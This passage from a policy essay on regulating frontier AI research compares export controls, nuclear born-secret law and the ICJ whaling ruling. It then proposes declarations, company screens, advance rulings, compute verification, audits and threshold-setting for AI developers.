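The United States didn't adopt the draft and went back to negotiate with the other Wassenaar states. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states narrowed the entry on tools to "command and control" systems, and exempted basic software updates and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) explains that vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. The Boston researcher could now send her explanation to the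 German company without a licence.

The American version took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. This version lets companies export these items to most destinations without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use the items on a system without its owner's permission. For the categories that already existed, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 980 shipments in 2020. Of these, 120 would now need a licence, and those 120 made up less than 5% of the total value.

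The exemption works partly because it depends on who receives the information, which an inspector can check more easily than a researcher's motives. A version for AI would need another condition, because an AI developer could use an outside evaluator's hacking tasks to make its model better at hacking, whereas a software company that learns of a flaw will usually repair it. A regulator could exempt the sharing of these tasks as long as the developer didn't train on them to improve the model's hacking ability.

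### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was much broader than either of these controls. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" (quoted in Physics World), as well as data on producing fissionable material, such as enriched uranium, and using it to generate power. Officials could release information they considered safe, but everything else in the category was restricted.

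Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". As Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’*, the government didn't have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. A physicist who worked out part of a bomb design from textbooks could therefore hold restricted data from the moment of discovery.

At first the category rarely affected private research, because few companies did any. Congress revised the law in 1954 so that a civilian nuclear industry could use some of the data. In the 1960s companies began to work on centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and on fusion driven by lasers. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of the subject, describes the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge as unstable in practice. Another review, *Born secret* (2021), describes KMS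 Industries, a Michigan firm that tried to develop laser fusion from the ideas of the physicist Keith Brueckner. Such researchers thought their ideas were their own because they had developed them without any connection to secret work, but the law treated those ideas the same as ideas that came from secret work.

The best-known test came in 1979, when The Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used public sources. The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data. The magazine refused, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

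In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren compared the harm that could follow from each possible mistake. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government might open the way to nuclear annihilation. He kept the ban in place. His reasoning is the same as in the earlier calculation of C / (C + M), with an enormous M.

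The restriction lasted six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. That September another Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case a day later (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). Energy Department officials suspected that sympathetic scientists at government laboratories had helped the writers. Morland's article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. As a result of the government's decision to drop the case, the Supreme Court never had a chance to decide whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

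The secret became public, but the law is still in force. Such a broad category has survived mainly for two reasons. The government funded most weapons research and employed most of the people who understood it, so it could enforce secrecy through clearances and contracts and seldom had to pursue outsiders. A reader of Morland's article also still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and fairly easy to detect. Scarce material probably did more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear powers. The Soviet Union, which had both spies and its own uranium programme, tested a bomb in 1949.

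AI research meets few of these conditions. Private companies pay for most of it, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next. The one-billion-parameter experiment described earlier costs about $170, so a born-secret rule for AI training methods would apply to anyone who has a good idea and can spend that much to test it. Very large training runs are more like uranium enrichment, since they need thousands of advanced chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity.

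### Whaling for science

The 1946 whaling convention lets each member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the hunters may sell the meat. In 1982 the convention's members agreed to stop commercial whaling. Japan objected at first, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme called JARPA in the Antarctic the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

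Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that the programme wasn't science. In 2014, 12 of the 16 judges at the International Court of Justice found that the permits fell outside the exemption (*Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014).

The judges asked whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Australia had proposed a definition of scientific research with four requirements, including peer review. The judges declined to adopt it because they thought it described good research rather than research in general. They also declined to write their own definition, to rule on the officials' private motives, or to accept Japan's own view of its purpose as decisive.

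JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. Japan could justify killing some whales, because researchers couldn't get some of the data any other way, but it had not justified killing so many.

A regulator can apply the same test to AI. Suppose a law exempts model training "for purposes of scientific research", and a university institute claims the exemption for a project funded by an AI company. The stated aim is to learn how reasoning improves with scale. The institute plans to train five models, using 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The first four cost about $15 million together, and the fifth costs $139 million.

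| What the judges considered | JARPA II | Question for the training project |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the method | No study of whether other methods could replace some of the killing | Could smaller models answer the question? |
| Scale | Twice as many minke whales as in JARPA's last years, for similar aims | Why does the largest run need 10^26 FLOP? |
| How researchers chose the numbers | Little analysis | Is there a calculation of the precision needed? |
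| Plan and practice | 103 minke whales in 2012–13 and no humpbacks at all, but unchanged targets | Did the institute train all five models? |
| Time frame | No end date | When does the project end, and what is due before then? |
| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither on the programme's aims | Has it published on reasoning and scale? |
| Cooperation | Little with related projects | Can other researchers study the models? |

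Suppose the plan requires a forecast of the largest model's score to within five points, and results from the four smaller models already predict it to within two. Training the largest model would then add little to the stated study. If the institute skipped two of the smaller models, trained the largest anyway, and then made it better at programming, the project would fail the test even if its staff were sincere scientists, because the stated aim wouldn't explain most of the computing.

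The project could also pass if earlier results suggested that a certain kind of reasoning appears only between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the institute committed to testing that claim, trained all five models and published the results. The sponsor's hope of making money wouldn't matter by itself, since the judges accepted that a programme can have more than one goal. But they ruled out killing extra whales to raise funds, so the institute couldn't enlarge the run to give its sponsor a better product. The EU's exemption is stricter because it requires research to be a model's sole purpose.

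A regulator can use the reasonableness test to catch false claims to a research exemption, but not to decide whether the exemption is wise. A project that passes the test still produces a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, as capable as one that a company trained for profit. If the regulator is worried about the model itself, it may be better to have no exemption at that size.

Timing is another difficulty. The judges had more than eight years of evidence about JARPA II, but an official deciding whether to permit the largest run could assess only its design. Once started, the run could finish in about 96 days on 30,000 chips. A permit might therefore cover only the four smaller models at first, and the official could decide on the largest once the institute had the smaller models' scores.

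The test may be more useful for checking whether supposedly applied work really is applied. If another firm used 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a letter-writing model, about 2,400 times what the hospital software firm needs, an official could reasonably ask what else the firm was training the model to do. The official wouldn't have to define general capability first.

Japan revoked the permits for JARPA II but started a new Antarctic programme in 2015, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources. In 2019 it left the convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The court's reading of the exemption was a success, but the judgment bound Japan only while it stayed in the convention.

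### Why some lines held

The definition of Restricted Data covers far more subject matter than the controls on encryption or intrusion software did, yet it has lasted much longer, largely in its original form. A broad definition can evidently survive if few people outside government have an ordinary reason to do what it describes. By contrast, banks and online shops needed strong encryption by the late 1990s, and software companies depend on people who look for flaws in their code. Rules that treated these groups as suspects quickly met organised opposition.

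It also matters whether the information alone is enough to produce the technology being controlled. Someone with Snuffle's code and a hash function had a working encryption system, but someone who had read Morland's article still lacked the materials to build a bomb. When a technology also requires materials or equipment that are hard to get, a leak does less damage, and officials can monitor those instead of the ideas. The judges in the whaling case had a similar advantage because they could compare Japan's stated aims with the number of whales it killed.

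On this evidence, strict controls on very large training runs have a fair chance of working for as long as those runs need scarce chips. A licence requirement for training methods or small experiments would be much more like the encryption controls. It would affect thousands of researchers with ordinary reasons for their work, and someone could send a banned method abroad in a few pages of code.

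## From definition to decision: declarations, checks and rulings

A definition of frontier research has no effect until an official applies it to a project, usually with incomplete information. An oversight body could do this in five steps: screen companies, require declarations of large projects, review the content of doubtful projects, give binding rulings to companies that ask in advance, and hear appeals.

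The screen would use facts a company already knows about itself, such as its revenue, its AI spending and the size of its largest training run. A company above the threshold would then declare every research programme it expects to use more than a set amount of computing, perhaps 10^24 operations, which cost about $1.4 million at the chip prices used earlier. Counting by programme matters here too, because 100 experiments of 10^22 operations each add up to 10^24.

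A declaration could be a short statement of the project's aim, the general kind of method, the planned computing, the model the team starts from and the tests it will use to judge success. Most declarations would be enough to classify the project. A company that says it is training its next general-purpose model is plainly doing general-capability R&D, while one that says it is training a model of DNA probably isn't.

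Officials could then spend their time on the projects in between. Halden, the invented payroll company, might declare a project that uses reinforcement learning to teach its model to work through tax cases. The aim is narrow, but the method might also improve the model's reasoning in other subjects. A reviewer could ask for the model's scores on general tests before and after a small trial.

### Why the company screen comes first

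Suppose a country has 10,000 AI projects, of which 100 are frontier research. A content test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. If officials apply it to every project, they flag 90 frontier projects and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flags are correct.

Now suppose a company screen first narrows the pool to 500 projects, including 95 of the 100 frontier projects. The same content test then flags about 106 projects, 81% of them correctly. The last column adds a duty to declare large projects at companies below the line. It assumes there are 50 such projects, three of which are frontier research. All the figures are illustrative.

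| | Content test alone | Company screen first | Screen, plus large projects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects to review | 10,000 | 500 | 550 |
| Frontier projects caught | 90 | About 86 | About 88 |
| Ordinary projects flagged | 495 | About 20 | About 23 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 81% | 80% |
| Frontier projects missed | 10 | About 14 | About 12 |

Officials would end up with the same 106 projects if they ran the content test first and the company screen afterwards, but they would do far more work. If a content review takes two working days, reviewing every project would keep about 90 people busy for a year, while reviewing 500 would take fewer than five people. Running the content test first would also put nearly 500 ordinary teams through questions about their research before the office ruled them out.

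The 81% may be too high. Ordinary projects at a large AI laboratory look more like frontier research than ordinary projects elsewhere do, so reviewers would probably make more mistakes there. If they wrongly flagged 20% of the laboratory's ordinary projects instead of 5%, only about half of the flags would be right.

The screen also excludes five frontier projects at companies below the line. Spot checks are a poor way to find them. If officials picked 200 of the 9,500 excluded projects at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of including one of the five. A duty based on the size of the project works better, and it would affect very few small companies.

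### Rulings and appeals

Many companies will want to know how a project will be classified before they commit money to it. In an advance ruling, the office would classify the project from the company's description, and the ruling would bind the office as long as the description was accurate and the company kept to it. American tax officials already issue private letter rulings on similar terms.

A ruling on research needs conditions because nobody knows yet what the research will find. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Halden's ruling might class the tax project as applied work as long as it uses less than 5 × 10^24 operations and raises the model's general test scores by no more than two points. If the scores rose by six points, Halden would have to report the result and the ruling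 would lapse. Such a condition would have suited DeepSeekMath.

The ruling should also expire after about a year. At the eight-month halving rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 65% in that time, so a limit on operations soon allows much more than the official intended.

The office could publish short summaries of its rulings without company names. The hospital software firm might then read that fine-tuning on a customer's documents counts as applied work, and wouldn't need to request its own ruling. Rivals could also learn from the summaries what a laboratory is trying, so the office might delay publication by six months or describe the methods only in general terms.

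The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mitt Romney and four others that never became law, sets out a fairly complete procedure for deciding whether a model may be released. Most of its steps would also suit research. A new office in the Commerce Department would have 90 days to review a model and five more to announce the result. If it prohibited a release, it would have to explain why and give the developer technical feedback. The developer could then request a second review, which would have priority, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each would have a 90-day limit.

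A developer who used every stage could wait about 280 days, three times as long as the 93-day training run in the earlier examples. That wait may be acceptable before a release, but it would stop most experiments. A ruling on research should take a few weeks at most. If a ruling can only lead to a duty to report, the project can start while the office decides.

Companies appeal when the office flags their work, but almost never when it clears it. Suppose all 106 flagged projects went to appeal, and the panel cleared 80% of the ordinary ones but also mistakenly cleared 5% of the frontier ones. About 95% of the remaining flags would be right, but missed frontier projects would rise from 14 to about 19. The office therefore needs the power to reopen a favourable ruling when new evidence emerges.

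Under the Romney bill, an appeal goes to the superior of the official who made the decision. An independent panel or a court would be more convincing. It could ask whether the stated aim explains the scale of the work, as the judges did in the whaling case.

### What records and sensors can establish

Companies write their own declarations, and governments mostly have to trust the figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

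Cloud companies hold the most readily available evidence. For billing and maintenance, they already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how much power and network capacity the chips use. These records can fairly easily be used to estimate how many operations the chips performed. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning at half of 10^25 operations would come after about 3.5 million chip-hours.

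The records don't show whether those hours were used for one training run, thousands of experiments or running a chatbot. Each provider also sees only its own data centres, and a laboratory that owns its chips has no provider to keep such records.

Identity checks on cloud customers show who is behind an account. The Romney bill would have required providers to collect a foreign customer's name, location and beneficial owners. Similar checks on domestic customers would help with the company screen, because officials could link subsidiaries of the same company that rent chips separately.

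Researchers have recently made good progress in telling training from inference by a chip's activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in data centres whose operators cooperated. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier used five seconds of recording to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data.

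An inspector who owns the probe doesn't have to rely on readings from the operator's software. But somebody has to install and guard the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one type of chip. Detection was also less reliable in some of their tests with disguised training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that checks a chip's activity against the operator's declaration. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does the declared work, such as answering users. The monitor then flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If the first recording is incomplete or the operator has tampered with it, the monitor can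 raise alarms constantly or miss the training altogether.

A rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, tolerable for a single chip, would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour across 30,000 chips. Inspectors would have to watch a sample of chips, or act only when many of them raised alarms together. A single false alarm is also too little data to estimate the rate reliably. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that would need far fewer meters because it uses the power draw of a whole data centre, but the power traces behind its results come from a mathematical model.

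Checking how chips are connected may be easier than checking how much electricity they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow connections outside it. It rates this among the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because it requires only existing technology. At the speed assumed earlier, such a group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, so an inspector who has checked the connections can be confident that it isn't contributing much to a very large run. The same group could still train a one-billion-parameter experimental model in 39 minutes.

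Inspectors could also sample the data that passes between servers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), devices that log this traffic could record random samples of what enters and leaves the chips, including the programs they run. But attaching such devices to individual chips would be very difficult, and devices placed further away reveal less.

All of these methods work best for checking simple claims, such as "this cluster only serves customers." An official can't tell from power and wiring what the work is for. The hospital software firm's fine-tuning and a laboratory's test of a new reasoning method are both training, while an AI agent that designs experiments for the next model is doing inference. To find out what a project is for, the official has to read its records or talk to the people who work on it.

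### Auditors, inspectors and employees

An auditor can begin by comparing the computing a company declares with the total its chips could supply. A company with 30,000 chips has about 263 million chip-hours a year. If its declared projects and customer service account for 240 million, the remaining 23 million would be enough for 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but the company should be able to show that from its logs. This comparison covers small experiments as well as large runs, although it doesn't reveal whether the company has described them honestly.

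Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, an audit can establish that a declaration agrees with the records an auditor has seen.

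Resident inspectors would see more, because they would be present while researchers plan and change their projects. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a standing team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. A resident inspector could notice that a team described as working on tax software spends its meetings discussing general reasoning. But inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its view of what counts as ordinary work, so the office should rotate them.

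Employees may know about an undeclared project long before any inspector does. In its findings for SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature calls whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase transparency". But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The law's special protections are for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests training methods would often be the first to see a misleading declaration but may not have that responsibility. A whistleblower's report can justify an inspection, but a lack of reports is not evidence that declarations are accurate.

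Article IX of MIRI's treaty goes furthest in checking people instead of machines. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is restricted and punishes violations. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident. The international Research Controls division could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. It could also monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do such research.

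Interviews are one of the few checks that could uncover a small experiment on ordinary chips. The people who matter most may also be few enough for an office to interview every year. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. But his figure doesn't include the many other researchers who can run small experiments and have good ideas.

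Tracking where researchers live and work would be hard to justify without a nearly complete ban on their field. Two other parts of Article IX would fit a much milder law. Officials could hold confidential interviews at companies the screen already covers, and researchers who accidentally discover a large general improvement during applied work could report it without fear of a penalty.

### Raising and lowering the line

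A fixed threshold gradually misses more of the capable models and catches more ordinary work, so someone has to be able to change the thresholds used in the screen and the declarations. The American and European rules give that power to different people.

| | Who can change the compute line | Direction | Timing | Likely error as efficiency improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years | Misses capable models |
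| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | No automatic formula | Covers too many ordinary models until the Commission acts |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after annual recommendations | Up or down | Whenever it passes a new law | Misses capable models while the legislature waits |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary in charge can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with changes taking effect at least 180 days after publication. The official must consider improvements in algorithms, which mostly favor a lower compute threshold, but cannot lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at one review takes about 1.25 × 10^25 at the next, two years later. Raising the threshold in the meantime would leave it even further above the compute needed. The ban on lowering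 the threshold gives small companies welcome certainty, because only Congress could extend the law to them, but it also means the law will miss more and more capable models.

The EU's line starts ten times lower. The Commission can move it through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic updates, and cites a recommendation to raise the line to 10^26 and review it regularly. Until the Commission acts, the list of covered models will probably grow with ordinary investment. Two provisions described earlier reduce the harm from an outdated line, because developers can argue that their models aren't among the most capable and the Commission can designate a model below the line. Both require officials to study individual models, so the EU's flexibility depends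 on having enough staff to do this.

California almost chose a faster method. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, but the definition changes only if legislators pass a bill, according to a later Assembly analysis. New California laws usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department recommended a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and legislators adopted it that year, it would apply from January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8, so the new threshold would already be too high.

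A better arrangement might treat the duties separately. An official could have the power to raise or lower the threshold for declarations, because a mistake means a few extra pages of paperwork for a company. The legislature could keep control of any change that subjects new companies to audits or licensing.

### Who decides

Research reviewers need to be people who could have done the research themselves, and AI laboratories pay such people very well. The U.S. Senate bill would have let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay. At least eight other agencies would each have lent it one or more employees for a year or longer. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but the head of the office needed experience only in national security. Fifty people would be plenty for 500 two-day reviews, but they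 couldn't also staff resident teams at every leading laboratory and answer hundreds of requests for rulings.

The FRONTIER Act would rely more on private organisations, which the government would license after checking their methods and independence from the AI industry. ARI argues that no healthy market for such organisations exists yet, so it would have government examiners do all the work at first and add private ones later. Officials would always judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. A similar division of work seems right for classifying research. A private auditor can check how many chip-hours a project used, but a public official should decide whether the project is frontier research, because that depends partly on the purpose of the law.

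According to Moses, one recent California law sets up voluntary audits by state-approved organisations, with the criteria for approval due in May 2027, and another creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a laboratory to have an audit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations from November that would make independent testing compulsory from training to deployment, under state standards. The recommendations, which are still proposals, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

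*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats the law mainly as a way to collect evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and officials verify what they say. Early choices, including which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how this works for years. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to become better at evaluating models and assessing companies. A system of research declarations would require the same abilities, because companies have the best information about their projects and a reason to describe them as ordinary.

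That report also shows how small the pool of experts is. One of its 13 writers now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field and bring knowledge into government, but they also mean that an official may be ruling on a future employer's research. This is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry, in either direction.

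Laboratories will reasonably worry about trade secrets, because a declaration describes unfinished research and a leak could help a rival more than a leaked report on a finished model would. The FRONTIER Act requires secure handling of sensitive reports. California exempts incident reports from public-records laws and publishes only an anonymous yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, at the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A research reviewer could work the same way and take away only the classification and a short statement of reasons.

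The reasons are the most important part of a ruling for an office to share with the company. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI supports strong federal powers over AI, so it was objecting to the missing criteria, not to officials' power to stop a release. Even if every refusal was justified, a developer who doesn't know the criteria can't tell what to fix, and other developers can't learn from the case.

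An emergency may leave no time for a full review, so ARI would let a few senior officials immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.
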